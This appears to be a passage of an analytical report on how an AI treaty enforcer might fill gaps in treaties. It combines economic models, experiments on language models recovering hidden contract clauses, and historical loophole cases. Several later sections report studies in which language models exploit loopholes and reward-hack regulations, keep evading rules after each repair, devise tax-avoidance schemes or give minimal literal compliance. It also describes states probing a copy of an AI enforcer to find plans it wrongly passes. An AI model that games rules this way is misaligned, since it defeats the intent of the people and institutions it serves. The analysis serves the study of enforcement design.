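If the exporter complains, each side pays the cost of a dispute. The tribunal receives an imperfect but unbiased signal of which policy is better for the two sides together, and rules accordingly. The ruling is assumed to take effect automatically, which is unrealistic for trade tribunals but fits an AI enforcer well.

The best arrangement turns on how often the tribunal is wrong:

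- If it is accurate enough, the governments should leave the treaty silent and let the tribunal fill the gaps.
- If its accuracy is middling, they should write a vague clause and let it interpret.
- If it is poor, they should write a vague or rigid clause and let it enforce only what is clear.

In the model, letting the tribunal override a clear obligation is never best. This agrees with the International Court of Justice's refusal in 1950 to rewrite the arbitration clause in the peace treaties. Leaving the treaty silent with a passive tribunal amounts to a permissive default, and it is never best either. A vague clause does better than silence because it at least stops the plainly harmful cases, although the model leaves out the effort of negotiating one.

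An imperfect tribunal can still produce the ideal outcome, because the threat of a ruling is often enough. Suppose that the tribunal's error rate is e and that a dispute leaves each state worse off by 1. In the merging case A gains 10 by merging, so it will try a harmful merger only if its expected gain from a wrong ruling, 10e, is greater than 1. If the error rate is below 10 per cent, A won't try. Now take a merger that should be allowed, in which A gains the same 10 and B loses only 5. B will complain in the hope of a wrong ruling only if 5e is greater than 1, so it won't complain if the error rate is below 20 per cent. At an error rate of 8 per cent, for example, A doesn't try the harmful merger and B doesn't complain about the other one, so there is no dispute.

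This result depends on disputes costing something, because the cost deters weak claims. If an AI enforcer reviewed every merger for free, A would attempt every harmful merger, B would contest every harmless one, and the enforcer would decide a share e of them wrongly. Cheap review, which designers usually count as an advantage of automation, has this drawback in the model. A fee or a penalty for failed attempts could restore some of the deterrent.

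Precedent has a similar drawback. A wrong ruling is worth more to whoever profits from it if it also governs the next identical case. If A is sure that another merger will arise and values it as highly as this one, A will start trying for a wrong ruling at an error rate of 5 per cent instead of 10. Precedent does save the cost of repeated disputes, but Maggi and Staiger find that this saving is decisive mainly when the tribunal is so inaccurate that the parties would go to it every time anyway. Governments can decide whether a tribunal's rulings bind it later. They have less choice with software, because a program that gives the same answer to the same facts creates precedents even if the governments don't want it to.

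Neither the number of disputes nor the share that complainants win is a good guide to how well the arrangement works. Complainants won 82 per cent of cases under the old trade agreement and 88 per cent under the World Trade Organization, yet Staiger shows that an unbiased tribunal could produce such figures if complaining costs much more than defending. Exporters would then seldom challenge protection that is jointly beneficial, so most disputes would be about harmful protection, which the tribunal usually rejects. Protection would still be more common than free trade, because it survives in the uncontested cases and in the harmful ones that the tribunal wrongly allows. *Learning by Ruling and Trade Disputes* (Maggi and Staiger, 2017) treats the falling number of disputes as a good sign that the tribunal has learned from earlier rulings. If disputes before an AI enforcer also fell, the enforcer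 might have become more accurate, or states might have stopped bothering to complain.

In the model, the tribunal is also unbiased, and both governments know how often it errs. Either assumption may be false for an AI enforcer.

### Comparing the three defaults

In Maggi and Staiger's model, governments consider what the tribunal will do when they choose to leave a treaty silent. When a gap is accidental, the treaty already exists, so the enforcer can only allow the conduct, block it or judge it. A simple calculation can compare these three defaults.

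Let q be the harmful share, the proportion of gap cases in which allowing the conduct leaves the parties jointly worse off. Let e now be the share of gap cases that a purposive enforcer decides wrongly. Suppose that wrongly allowing conduct and wrongly blocking it each leave the parties jointly 15 worse off than the right decision would. In the merging case, they lose 15 when the enforcer allows a merger from which A gains 10 and B loses 25, and they forgo 15 when it blocks a merger from which A would gain 25 and B would lose 10.

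A permissive default goes wrong in every harmful case, so its expected loss per gap is 15q. A prohibitive default goes wrong in all the others and loses 15(1−q). A purposive default loses 15e. Filling is therefore best only when e is below both q and 1−q. With an error rate of 20 per cent, the losses are:

| Harmful share q | Permissive | Prohibitive | Purposive | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 13.5 | 3 | Permissive |
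| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 3 | Purposive |
| 0.9 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 3 | Prohibitive |

The benchmark for a purposive enforcer is the better of the two blunt rules. An enforcer that is right four times in five beats both when gap cases are evenly split between harmful and harmless. If nine gaps in ten are harmful, it does worse than blocking everything, which is right nine times in ten. Early measurements of e come from experiments such as *Generative Gap Filling*, which hides a negotiated term of a real contract and asks readers to predict it.

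Nobody has measured q for any treaty, and parties who have no idea whether most gaps are harmful might as well assume that half are. This uncertainty seems to favour filling, because the loss from filling doesn't depend on q, but q and e tend to be uncertain for the same reason. If merging is so new that A and B can't tell whether it is usually harmful, an enforcer may not be able to tell in a particular case. Both numbers may also change, since states will change their conduct once they know the default. The parties can do better by estimating q separately for different kinds of gap. It is probably high for conduct that closely imitates what the treaty bans, and low for conduct that only uses the same equipment.

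The calculation adds up the two states' losses and ignores who bears them. The burdens may even out over many gaps if A and B are alike. But if only A has the skill to merge models, the burden of a prohibitive default always falls on A, and A may refuse to sign even if the joint loss is small.

### Unequal stakes and irreversible harm

Wrong outcomes seldom cost the same in both directions. Let H be the joint loss from allowing a harmful act and F the joint loss from blocking a beneficial one. Permission now loses qH per gap and prohibition loses (1−q)F, so prohibition is the better of the two when

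q > F / (F + H).

When the stakes are equal, the threshold is one half, but it falls sharply if a wrongly permitted act can't be undone. Suppose each error causes a loss of 15 a year. If the enforcer wrongly blocks a merger, the two states can correct the mistake after a year, so the loss, F, is 15. If it wrongly allows one, A can copy the merged model and nobody can recall it. Over ten years, without discounting later losses, the loss, H, is 150. The threshold is then 15/165, or one in eleven, so prohibition is the better default whenever more than one gap in eleven is harmful.

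A single error rate is no longer enough to judge a purposive enforcer. Suppose, with these stakes, that the harmful share is 20 per cent and the enforcer decides 10 per cent of gap cases wrongly. Prohibition loses 12 per gap and permission loses 30. If half the enforcer's errors are wrongful permissions, filling loses 8.25, the least of the three. If nine in ten are wrongful permissions, filling loses 13.65, and prohibition is better. Anyone testing such a system should therefore report wrongful permissions and wrongful blocks separately.

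This reasoning can justify too much blocking. If B claims that a merged model might cause a catastrophe, with H at 15,000, the threshold falls to about one in a thousand, and the enforcer would block almost anything B was afraid of. The formula doesn't prevent a party from exaggerating H, so the parties would have to agree in advance on how to estimate it. Delay can also do permanent damage. In a treaty on dangerous pathogens, an enforcer that blocked unlisted vaccine research during an epidemic would cause deaths that no later correction could reverse, and F might then be larger than H.

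## How well do AI models fill gaps?

Whether a purposive default does better than allowing or blocking everything depends on the enforcer's error rate, e. The closest thing to a measurement of e comes from private contracts, so it applies to treaties only by analogy.

American law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman ran the experiments in *Generative Gap Filling* to test scholars' long-held assumption that when a contract is silent on a point, the rest of the text contains little evidence of what the parties wanted. If they are right, a judge who supplies the missing term must be relying on something else, such as the law's usual defaults or a personal view of good policy. If the assumption is wrong, readers should be able to recover a hidden clause from the rest of the text.

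### Hiding a clause

Arbel and Hoffman began with three contracts from American court files, chosen because the models had probably not seen them in training. They removed one negotiated clause from each, wrote a dispute that the clause would have settled, and gave readers the rest of the contract with four possible answers. In the first contract, between a touring rapper and a talent agency, the removed clause entitled the agency to its commission even if the show never took place, unless the agency's own gross negligence was the cause. Readers had to decide whether the agency could claim the commission after the artist slipped, fell and cancelled. The clause removed from the second contract required a client who settled a case without his lawyers to pay them their full fee. The clause removed from the third required a tea company to pay for bottles that its supplier had made in reliance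 on its forecasts.

A random guess would be right 25 per cent of the time. The 465 lay readers scored 55 per cent, and the 77 law students did barely better. The 48 lawyers and judges, who had a median of 18.5 years in practice, scored 59 per cent. The differences between these human groups were not statistically significant. Six language models averaged 88.3 per cent, ranging from 70 per cent for GLM 5.1 to 100 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Because there were only three contracts, the averages describe these disputes better than contracts in general.

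The models did much worse on the bottle contract, where they beat the lawyers but only matched lay readers and students. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong assumed that the company owed money only for signed purchase orders, which is a common arrangement but not the one in this contract.

Models and people who answered correctly were then asked about a detail of the hidden clause, such as the price of the surplus bottles. The models got both questions right 54 per cent of the time and people about 26 per cent. But in the 84 model runs that reached the question about the bottle price, no answer was correct. In 81 of them the model picked the price stated in the first section of the contract, although the hidden clause used current market prices or the cost of materials and storage. The models were better at recovering an obligation than its terms, and an enforcer that extends the compute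 cap to merged models needs to recover both.

### Usual and unusual terms

A model can recover a hidden clause because the surrounding text implies it, or because most contracts of that kind contain a similar clause. To separate the two, Arbel and Hoffman rewrote each contract to favour the other side, and the models' accuracy fell to 60 per cent. When the models were given only the contract's title and the dispute, accuracy was 68 per cent. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one third from the contract's own wording. The proportions varied a good deal between contracts. Without the text, the models did just as well on the fee agreement and the bottle contract, but their accuracy on the rapper's contract dropped almost to chance.

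Arbel and Hoffman then collected 119 further commercial contracts from filings with the US securities regulator. Almost all were too recent to have been in the training data of the two models with published cut-off dates. The six models recovered 87 per cent of the hidden clauses. They scored highest on documents that follow a template (98 per cent for promissory notes) and lowest on clauses that parties tend to negotiate individually (61 per cent for promises to cover the other side's losses).

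The models were right 93.6 per cent of the time when the hidden clause matched the usual market or legal default, and 59.8 per cent of the time when it reversed that default. Another model sorted the clauses into these two groups, so Arbel and Hoffman treat the split as suggestive. A reader who knew only the defaults would have scored close to zero on the unusual clauses, so the models do get information from the text. The split and the overall score together imply that fewer than one clause in five was unusual. A collection with more unusual clauses would have produced a lower score, and such clauses are probably overrepresented in real disputes, since parties who can predict the answer tend to settle.

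A test on 145 contracts came closer to what an enforcer faces in a real gap, because the models had to write the missing clause themselves instead of choosing from four answers. GPT-5.6 graded the results. The models succeeded 53 per cent of the time from a description of the dispute alone, and 61 per cent when they also had the contract. They did better on the simpler question of which party should win, answering correctly 76 per cent of the time from the description and 82 per cent with the contract in a preliminary set of sixty. Reading the contract helped more with the hardest disputes, where accuracy rose from 26 to 49 per cent, though that is no better than guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question.

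### Why a panel of models is a weak check

Acting only when several models agree gives less protection when the models make the same mistakes. In Arbel and Hoffman's test, all six models failed on five of the 119 contracts. Six independent models that were each wrong 13 per cent of the time would all fail on the same contract only about four or five times in a million. Each of the five clauses reversed a convention. One let a company that had licensed some rights pass them on to anybody without the owner's consent.

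The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.54. A correlation of zero would mean that one model's mistakes gave no clue to another's, and a correlation of one would mean that both always failed on the same contracts. A standard formula for averaging correlated measurements shows how much this weakens a panel. If n models have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about

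n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models. With six models and a correlation of 0.54, that is 6/3.7, or about 1.6.

Agreement among the models still has some value. All six gave the same answer on 89 contracts, and that answer was right on 87. But both failures involved unusual terms, and nothing in the models' answers distinguished them from the 87 successes. If six models agree that a cap on computation also covers merging, B may have little more evidence than one model's guess about what such treaties normally contain.

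### Naming the model in advance

Arbel and Hoffman propose that parties write a choice-of-model clause, which names the AI system whose reading will count when the agreement is silent, much as contracts already name their governing law. The clause would also specify how to word the question and which tools the system may use. It would stop each side from trying out models after a dispute has begun and citing whichever one favours it. Arbel and Hoffman would treat the model's prediction as evidence, which the other side could challenge and a judge would weigh. They reject letting a model decide by itself, so an AI enforcer would go well beyond what they recommend.

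States would find such a clause harder to write than companies do. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that a clause naming a model without a version should include its successors, as references to technical standards often do. Under a treaty that lasts for decades, the answer to the same question might then change with each new version. If the states specified a single version instead, it would become outdated. A clause that named a panel of models would also need a rule for ties, since requiring a strict majority of the six models left eight of the 119 contracts without an answer.

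The clause would also change which gaps remain, because once A and B know which model will fill them, they can run the draft treaty through it before signing. Fewer gaps would then be accidental, so a larger share of those remaining would be deliberate, and predictions are least suited to filling deliberate gaps. Suppose A sees that the model would extend the cap to merging, dislikes this, and signs without raising it. B can argue that A accepted the prediction, much as a party accepts a known default rule by not writing a different one. A can answer that it kept quiet only because raising the subject would have wrecked the talks.

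### The critics and the reply

In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that language models are not yet fit to interpret law in court. They repeated Arbel and Hoffman's experiment on a prenuptial agreement, in which millions of dollars depended on whether a first or a second divorce filing ended the marriage. The original model had favoured "second" by more than 100 to 1, but a later version favoured "first" by more than 2 to 1. Changing "the filing" to "the date of the filing" in the answer reversed the preference again. When they offered the answers as options A and B, leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic both picked A, whichever answer it stood for, so two models can agree for a reason unrelated to the contract.

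Other researchers report similar instability. According to Grimmelmann and colleagues, *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (2025), by Brandon Waldon and colleagues, found that subtle changes in a prompt had a large effect on models' judgements about language. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which shares two authors with that paper, found that slight changes in a question's format could lead to very different conclusions. It also found that the models' answers were at best moderately correlated with people's answers to similar questions. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi reached a similar conclusion about the reliability of models not adapted for legal work.

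Some of this evidence is dated. The models that always picked option A belonged to the GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 families, which are much older than those in the hidden-clause experiments. Arbel and Hoffman also varied the position of the right answer to guard against that bias. They reanalysed Choi's results, which cover five disputes with 2,000 rewordings of each question. By their count, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3 per cent of rewordings in two of the disputes, but in between 28 and 52 per cent in two others. They add that, on questions of ordinary meaning, individual people differed from the average human answer about as much as the models did.

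Arbel and Hoffman have a stake in this reanalysis, but even on their figures the critics are right about contested questions, where a change in the prompt's wording could decide the outcome. A state with any influence over that wording could exploit this. The comparison with people is fair, but human judges differ from one another, so another court may correct a mistake. An enforcer that always uses the same model and prompt will tend to repeat its mistakes.

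Critics object more fundamentally that nobody has access to a true answer about legal meaning against which to test a model. Hiding a clause is a good reply, because the model can be tested against the parties' own words. But this works only for clauses that once existed, and a written clause leaves traces elsewhere in the document. In the rapper's contract, another section stated that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission, which nearly gives away the hidden clause. If the parties had never thought about cancellation, that sentence would probably not have been there. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge this difficulty. They suggest that real gaps might be easier to fill, because parties tend not to write down what is obvious, or harder, because gaps that reach a court often involve events nobody foresaw.

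Grimmelmann and colleagues also doubt that choosing a model in advance would help. If details of the prompt can change the outcome, the parties have to agree on those details too, and they might as well negotiate the disputes they expect. This argument is persuasive for merging if both states foresee it, but less so for techniques that nobody has thought of, because without an agreed method the states would have no agreement on how to handle them.

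### From contracts to treaties

Arbel and Hoffman mention treaties as a possible use of their method, but they tested none. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran ran an experiment closer to international law, giving OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. They based it on a real case from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). In an earlier experiment, 31 American federal judges had decided the same appeal in versions that differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy. But the judges' rate of upholding the decision shifted by 45 percentage points with a legally irrelevant change in the defendant, while a weak precedent had no detectable effect.

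A treaty enforcer should ignore a party's personal appeal, so this result is encouraging. But the appeal tested whether a model follows precedent, and there may be none to follow when a treaty has a gap. In a lecture reported in UChicago Law's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued that AI is unlikely to replace human judges soon. Research on AI and international law is still at an early stage. *Large Language Models and International Law* calls for more empirical research, and *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) presents a pilot method for testing models on human rights.

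Models will probably make more errors on treaties than on contracts, because they did best where they had seen many similar documents. Some treaties, such as those on investment and double taxation, follow templates as loan agreements do, and a model might fill their gaps nearly as well. But a treaty capping AI training has hardly any precedents, so a model filling its gaps would have to borrow from arms control or export rules, whose parties wanted different things.

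Treaties are also more often custom-written than contracts are. Arbel and Hoffman advise against using their method on unusual, one-off deals unless the parties have expressly agreed to it. The method works because the terms of a contract depend on one another. A high price, for instance, may show that the seller took on a risk. In a treaty, what a state gets for a concession may be in another agreement or an informal promise. If B accepted a loose definition of a training run because A had dropped a tariff, no reader could infer that from the compute treaty.

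Arbel and Hoffman exclude deliberate silence from their claims, because parties who disagreed had no common intention to recover. Their experiments could not show whether a model recognises such a case, because every hidden clause had a right answer and the four options in the original disputes did not include the possibility that the parties had left the matter open. If A had refused B's proposed ban on merging, a model would probably supply the ban anyway, as would an enforcer that reasons only from purpose.

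Researchers could hide clauses in treaties too, but a fair test would be difficult. Models have probably been trained on most published treaties and commentaries on them, so a correct answer might come from memory. There are too few new treaties to provide a hundred fresh examples quickly. A useful test would also have to include real gaps with a known negotiating history, and mark a model wrong for supplying a term the parties had refused.

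### What the error rates imply

The comparison of defaults charged the parties 15 for every wrong decision. If three gap cases in ten are harmful (q = 0.3), allowing everything leads to an expected loss of 4.5 per gap, and blocking everything to a loss of 10.5. Filling is then the best default only if the enforcer errs in fewer than 30 per cent of cases. The experiments give error rates on both sides of that line:

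| Task, with the contract available | Error rate | Expected loss per gap |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of four terms in the three original contracts | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| Choosing one of four terms when the right one reverses the usual default | 0.40 | 6.0 |
| Deciding which party should win | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| Writing the missing term | 0.39 | 5.9 |

On these figures, a purposive enforcer would do better than permission on ordinary terms and worse on unusual ones. If it were right 93.6 per cent of the time when the missing term was usual and 59.8 per cent when it was not, it would do better overall unless more than about seven gaps in ten called for an unusual term. This wide margin depends on models doing as well on treaties as on contracts, and the advantage disappears if the enforcer has to draft the term instead of choosing one. The experiments also don't show how many of the errors would allow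 harmful conduct and how many would block useful conduct, which matters when only one kind of error can be undone.

The experiments also used a different standard of correctness from the one behind e. In the comparison of defaults, a decision is right if it leaves the two states jointly better off, whereas the experiments tested whether an answer matched what the parties wrote. Terms can also reflect bargaining power, haste or a concession on another subject. Suppose the treaty had contained a clause allowing mergers, which B accepted under pressure, and an experimenter hid it from a model. A model that recovered the clause would get full marks. But if A then gained 10 from a merger and B lost 25, that answer would leave the two states jointly 15 worse off than if the model had wrongly predicted a ban.

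The error rates in the table could therefore be too high or too low for the calculation. Recovering the term is still the right aim if an enforcer's duty is to carry out the bargain, good or bad, as most courts claim to do. But if A and B never considered merging, they made no bargain about it, so the enforcer can only predict what they would have agreed or judge what would be best for them. Its designers can learn something about the first task from the experiments, but very little about the second.

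## How would states exploit an enforcer that treats silence as permission?

An enforcer with a permissive default never has to predict a missing term, so the error rates of gap-filling models don't affect it. Its weakness is that states can choose where they act. If conduct that no term covers always passes, a state that wants to escape a limit will look for such conduct, or will make sure during the talks that some exists. It can make four moves, usually in this order:

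1. During the negotiations, it keeps the matter out of the text.
2. After signing, it designs its conduct to fall just outside a definition.
3. It shifts money and effort from the restricted category into the unrestricted one.
4. When another party proposes an amendment to close the gap, it refuses or delays.

Under the compute treaty, State A could insist on a cap that mentions only training runs, keep each run just below the cap, spend what it saves on research into merging runs, and reject State B's later proposal to count merged runs together.

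States have made these moves under treaties that only people enforced, so the record is evidence about AI enforcement only by analogy. A treaty's silence also didn't necessarily cause what states did next. It was part of the cause if the treaty's limits on other things led states to do what it didn't mention. If they would have done the same without a treaty, the silence only failed to stop them.

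### Cruisers after the Washington treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended a race to build battleships. According to its text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), the treaty capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also capped total carrier tonnage. Any other warship, including a cruiser, could displace at most 10,000 tons and carry guns of at most 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have.

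The negotiators deliberately left cruiser numbers unlimited. Naval Gazing (2018), a history blog, reports that Britain thought it needed 70 to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted. By its account, the argument grew so heated that the delegates dropped any limit on numbers or total tonnage. Szudarek (2014), in *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*, mentions French objections instead. Either way, Britain kept its lead in cruisers.

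The competition then moved to cruisers. *Treaty Cruiser*, an article on the GlobalSecurity website, observes that the limit on size became a minimum as well as a maximum, because no navy wanted a cruiser weaker than the treaty allowed. Japan also took advantage of the treaty's definition of an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons. Smaller carriers did not count towards Japan's limit of 81,000 tons, so in 1929 Japan began building the *Ryūjō*, with a planned displacement of about 8,000 tons.

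In 1927 President Coolidge called a conference in Geneva to extend the limits to cruisers. The American delegation proposed a cap of around 250,000 tons, which, as Naval Gazing (2019) points out, suited the number of cruisers the US Navy planned to buy. Britain wanted to divide cruisers into heavy and light and limit only the heavy ones, which would have kept light cruisers unrestricted. According to Szudarek, most British ministers thought a failed conference would be less bad than accepting the American demands, and the conference failed after six weeks. According to Hall (1982), an Oxford thesis on the naval treaties, Anglo-American relations were at their lowest point afterwards.

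The gap on cruiser numbers lasted eight years, until the London Naval Treaty of 1930 allowed Britain 15 heavy cruisers, the United States 18 and Japan 12. The treaty also counted small carriers like the *Ryūjō*. It limited destroyers to 1,850 tons each, which, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, stopped navies from building larger ships and calling them destroyers.

Demand for cruisers predated the treaty's silence in 1922. *Treaty Cruiser* notes that the US Navy had already spent two years designing 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns and thought nothing smaller worth building. But the treaty ended the battleship race, which left rival navies with money to spend on something else, and it gave them all the same size to aim for. The strict limit on battleships and the loose one on cruisers together probably explain part, but not all, of the cruiser race.

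### Warheads after SALT I

The SALT I agreement of May 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers for five years. It left the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,618, but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Both countries were developing missiles whose warheads could each hit a different target. By 1975 the United States had put 550 Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, into silos that had held single-warhead missiles, which raised the number of warheads in those silos from 550 to 1,650. The Soviet Union followed, and eventually had 308 silos for a missile that could carry ten warheads.

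In 1970, the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on multiple warheads in a form the other was bound to reject. The American version required inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet version banned production and deployment but allowed testing, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up. Canfil cites American conduct in Cold War arms talks as an example of a state promoting wording that leaves out technologies in which it expects to lead, and compares it with Russia's conduct over novichok.

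The agreement also forbade converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, without defining "heavy". The American delegation declared that it would count as heavy any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one. Soviet negotiators did not accept this definition, and the Soviet Union later replaced many of its light missiles with the SS-19, which was much larger. Although "heavy" was strictly a vague standard and not a gap, an enforcer that acts only on a likely breach would probably have allowed the SS-19 too.

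The United States deployed its first Minuteman III in 1970, two years before the agreement, so the silence on warheads did not cause the build-up. At most, the freeze on launchers made extra warheads more attractive because they were the remaining way to expand. The United States gained from the silence but came to regret it. Henry Kissinger, who had directed American policy in the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world in which both sides had multiple-warhead missiles. By then the American lead was temporary, and neither side would give the missiles up. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have limited them, but the US Senate never approved it.

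### Mining in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets every state explore and use outer space, and forbids national appropriation of the Moon and other celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, "or by any other means". It does not mention extracted minerals. In 2015 the United States passed a law entitling its citizens to own and sell the space resources they obtain. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Supporters of these laws compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. Opponents answer that the treaty has no gap here, because taking the minerals is a way of appropriating the body that contains them.

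The Moon Agreement of 1979 gave states one chance to settle the question. It made the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and provided for an international regime to govern mining, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A working group of the UN's space committee is now trying again. Its vice-chair circulated the United Nations' *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* in March 2025. UNOOSA's later *Updated Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* separates concepts on which the group seems to have a common understanding from wording it has yet to discuss in detail.

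In April 2026 the group's chair told the committee's legal subcommittee that the group planned to send states a consolidated draft by early September and hold up to six further meetings from 24 September, aiming for consensus by 2027 (United Nations, *Outer Space*, automatic transcript). The committee works by consensus, so a single member can hold up the text. Even if the group succeeds, it will have produced only recommendations, twelve years after the American law.

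Silence mattered more here than in the naval and missile cases. The interest in mining came from companies and from governments that hoped to attract them, but the silence gave the governments that passed these laws a legal argument. They wanted to stay within the treaty, and an express ban would have forced them to give up the plan or break the treaty openly. Commercial mining has not begun, so nobody knows yet whether the outcome is harmful. Each new law that other states do not object to is practice that supporters can cite when they interpret the treaty.

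### Searching a treaty by machine

Finding a loophole has usually taken skilled people a long time. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi list AI agents exploiting loopholes, whether or not a state orders it, among the main obstacles to treaties on advanced AI. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models can already do some of the work of finding loopholes, though all the experiments used domestic or invented rules.

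Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated sets of rules, 32 of them from real regulations that governments had amended after people found loopholes. They removed the amendments and trained a language model to earn the highest score it could under the original rules, without asking it to find loopholes. The model wrote plans in ordinary language, and a second model worked out what each plan would achieve. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it and continued.

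The trained model found 61 per cent of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed, and 91 per cent of the strategies it found matched an amendment. In the airline ticket case, a single plan covered nine of the ten loopholes. But the same model without the training found 54 per cent when the researchers sampled many plans from it, so most of the ability was already there. Some of it may have been memory, since the amendments are public. On 20 sets of rules from fictional worlds, which the model could not have read about, the trained model found 52 per cent of the planted loopholes and untrained sampling found 61 per cent. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but these figures also cast doubt on how much the training adds.

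The more important result for treaties is that the model kept finding loopholes after each repair, throughout the 100 rounds that Liu and colleagues ran on five of the real regulations. Its later plans often kept the old trick while matching the wording of the new rule. Multiplying the penalties by twenty delayed the first success but hardly changed how many loopholes the model found. This was a simulation, and another model judged whether a strategy matched an amendment, although that judge agreed with human reviewers in 93 of 100 cases. If the result carries over to treaties, B could win an amendment against merging and then face a slightly different technique with the same effect.

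Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested whether models could invent tax-avoidance schemes. For each of 36 known American schemes, they gave models the relevant law, the client's circumstances and the goal, but not the scheme itself. A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5. One of the working schemes appears to be new.

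The models were worse at checking schemes, which is closer to an enforcer's job. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known scheme so that the scheme would certainly fail. Three newer models each called between 12 and 20 of the 36 broken schemes "viable", meaning that a reasonable legal argument supported them. None called a broken scheme "correct", but that result is uninformative because the researchers had revised the broken steps until none did. An enforcer with the same tendency to agree would permit conduct that the treaty restricts, as well as conduct in real gaps.

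*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) reports a weaker result. Lawyers planted a serious flaw in existing legislation, for instance by narrowing a definition so that the main duties no longer covered much of the intended conduct. Of the six models tested, the best found the flaw 10 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 points. The test was harder than a state's task in one respect, because only the planted flaw counted as correct, while a state can use any loophole it finds. The models also date from mid-2025, so the score is a poor guide to current ones.

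A model may also exploit a loophole even when it understands what the other side meant. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with requests, then asked for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B gave exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000, although in a separate test it always recognised that the person wanted more than one. Other models, including most of the Qwen family, gave more. A state that told its agents to follow a treaty but get as much computation as it allows would be giving them a similar pair of instructions.

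### Rehearsing against the enforcer

A state with a copy of an AI enforcer could submit thousands of variations of a plan until one passed. It cannot test plans on a judge this way, and a court's decision is hard to predict. State A would have a good claim to a copy, because it would want to test the enforcer before accepting its authority and because a treaty-following agent would run on State A's computers.

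Under a permissive default, many plans would pass because no term covers them, and A would only need to find out where the terms stop. But rehearsal also exposes the enforcer's mistakes. Suppose the treaty does forbid a plan, and the enforcer wrongly passes 2 per cent of its variations. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of n variations passes is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ.

If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 2 per cent for a single attempt and 87 per cent for 100 attempts. Real mistakes would be related, so A might need more attempts or might never succeed. Still, an error rate measured on ordinary cases greatly understates the rate on cases that A has selected because the enforcer gets them wrong. The nearest thing to a test of this is the training loop in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the model also received no reward for a plan that broke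 a current rule, and learned to write plans that didn't.

The parties could keep the only copy of the enforcer on neutral computers, limit the number of questions and show each side what the other has asked. This would discourage states from looking for loopholes, but it would also discourage honest questions, since each one would reveal a plan to the other side. A state could still train a model to imitate the enforcer, using the enforcer's past decisions, and test its plans on that model.

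B can search for loopholes too, and before signing this helps both sides. Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators test draft rules in this way. After signing, A can use a gap as soon as it finds one, but B needs A's agreement to close a gap that favours A. Canfil describes the same imbalance for new technologies in general. If an existing restriction applies, the disadvantaged state can accuse its rival of a breach, but if none applies, it has to offer something to bring the rival back to negotiations.

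### What searching does to the losses

In the comparison of defaults, a permissive enforcer's expected loss per gap was 15q, where q is the harmful share of gap cases and was treated as fixed. But a permissive default gives A a reason to create more gap cases, mostly ones that defeat the cap. If this raises q from 0.3 to 0.6, the expected loss per gap doubles from 4.5 to 9.

The total loss grows faster than the share of harmful cases, because the number of cases also grows. Suppose 20 gap cases would ordinarily arise, 6 of them harmful, and A's search adds 15 harmful ones. The harmful share doubles from 30 to 60 per cent, while the number of harmful cases rises from 6 to 21.

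| | Gap cases | Harmful cases | Total loss if permitted | Total loss if blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a search | 20 | 6 | 90 | 210 |
| With a search | 35 | 21 | 315 | 210 |

Blocking everything causes the same loss in both rows, because it is wrong only in the 14 harmless cases and A gains nothing by searching for conduct that the enforcer will block. Permission is much better than blocking before A searches, but clearly worse afterward. Parties who estimated q from disputes under older treaties would therefore choose permission, then find that this choice had made their estimate wrong.

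The example assumes that everything A finds is harmful, but A is looking for conduct that benefits A, and some of it may do B little harm. The more closely the unrestricted conduct can replace what the treaty restricts, the more q rises. It would rise a lot if merging worked nearly as well as a large training run. Adding warheads to a fixed number of missiles was a similarly close substitute for adding missiles.

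### The case for permission

The best argument for a permissive default is that some treaties might not exist without their gaps. In 1922, insisting on a limit on cruiser numbers might have prevented agreement on battleships, and the cruiser dispute was enough by itself to make the Geneva conference fail five years later. Similarly, the SALT negotiators might never have reached an agreement if it had to include multiple warheads. The parties may be better off with a treaty that has a gap than with no treaty, even when one of them exploits the gap.

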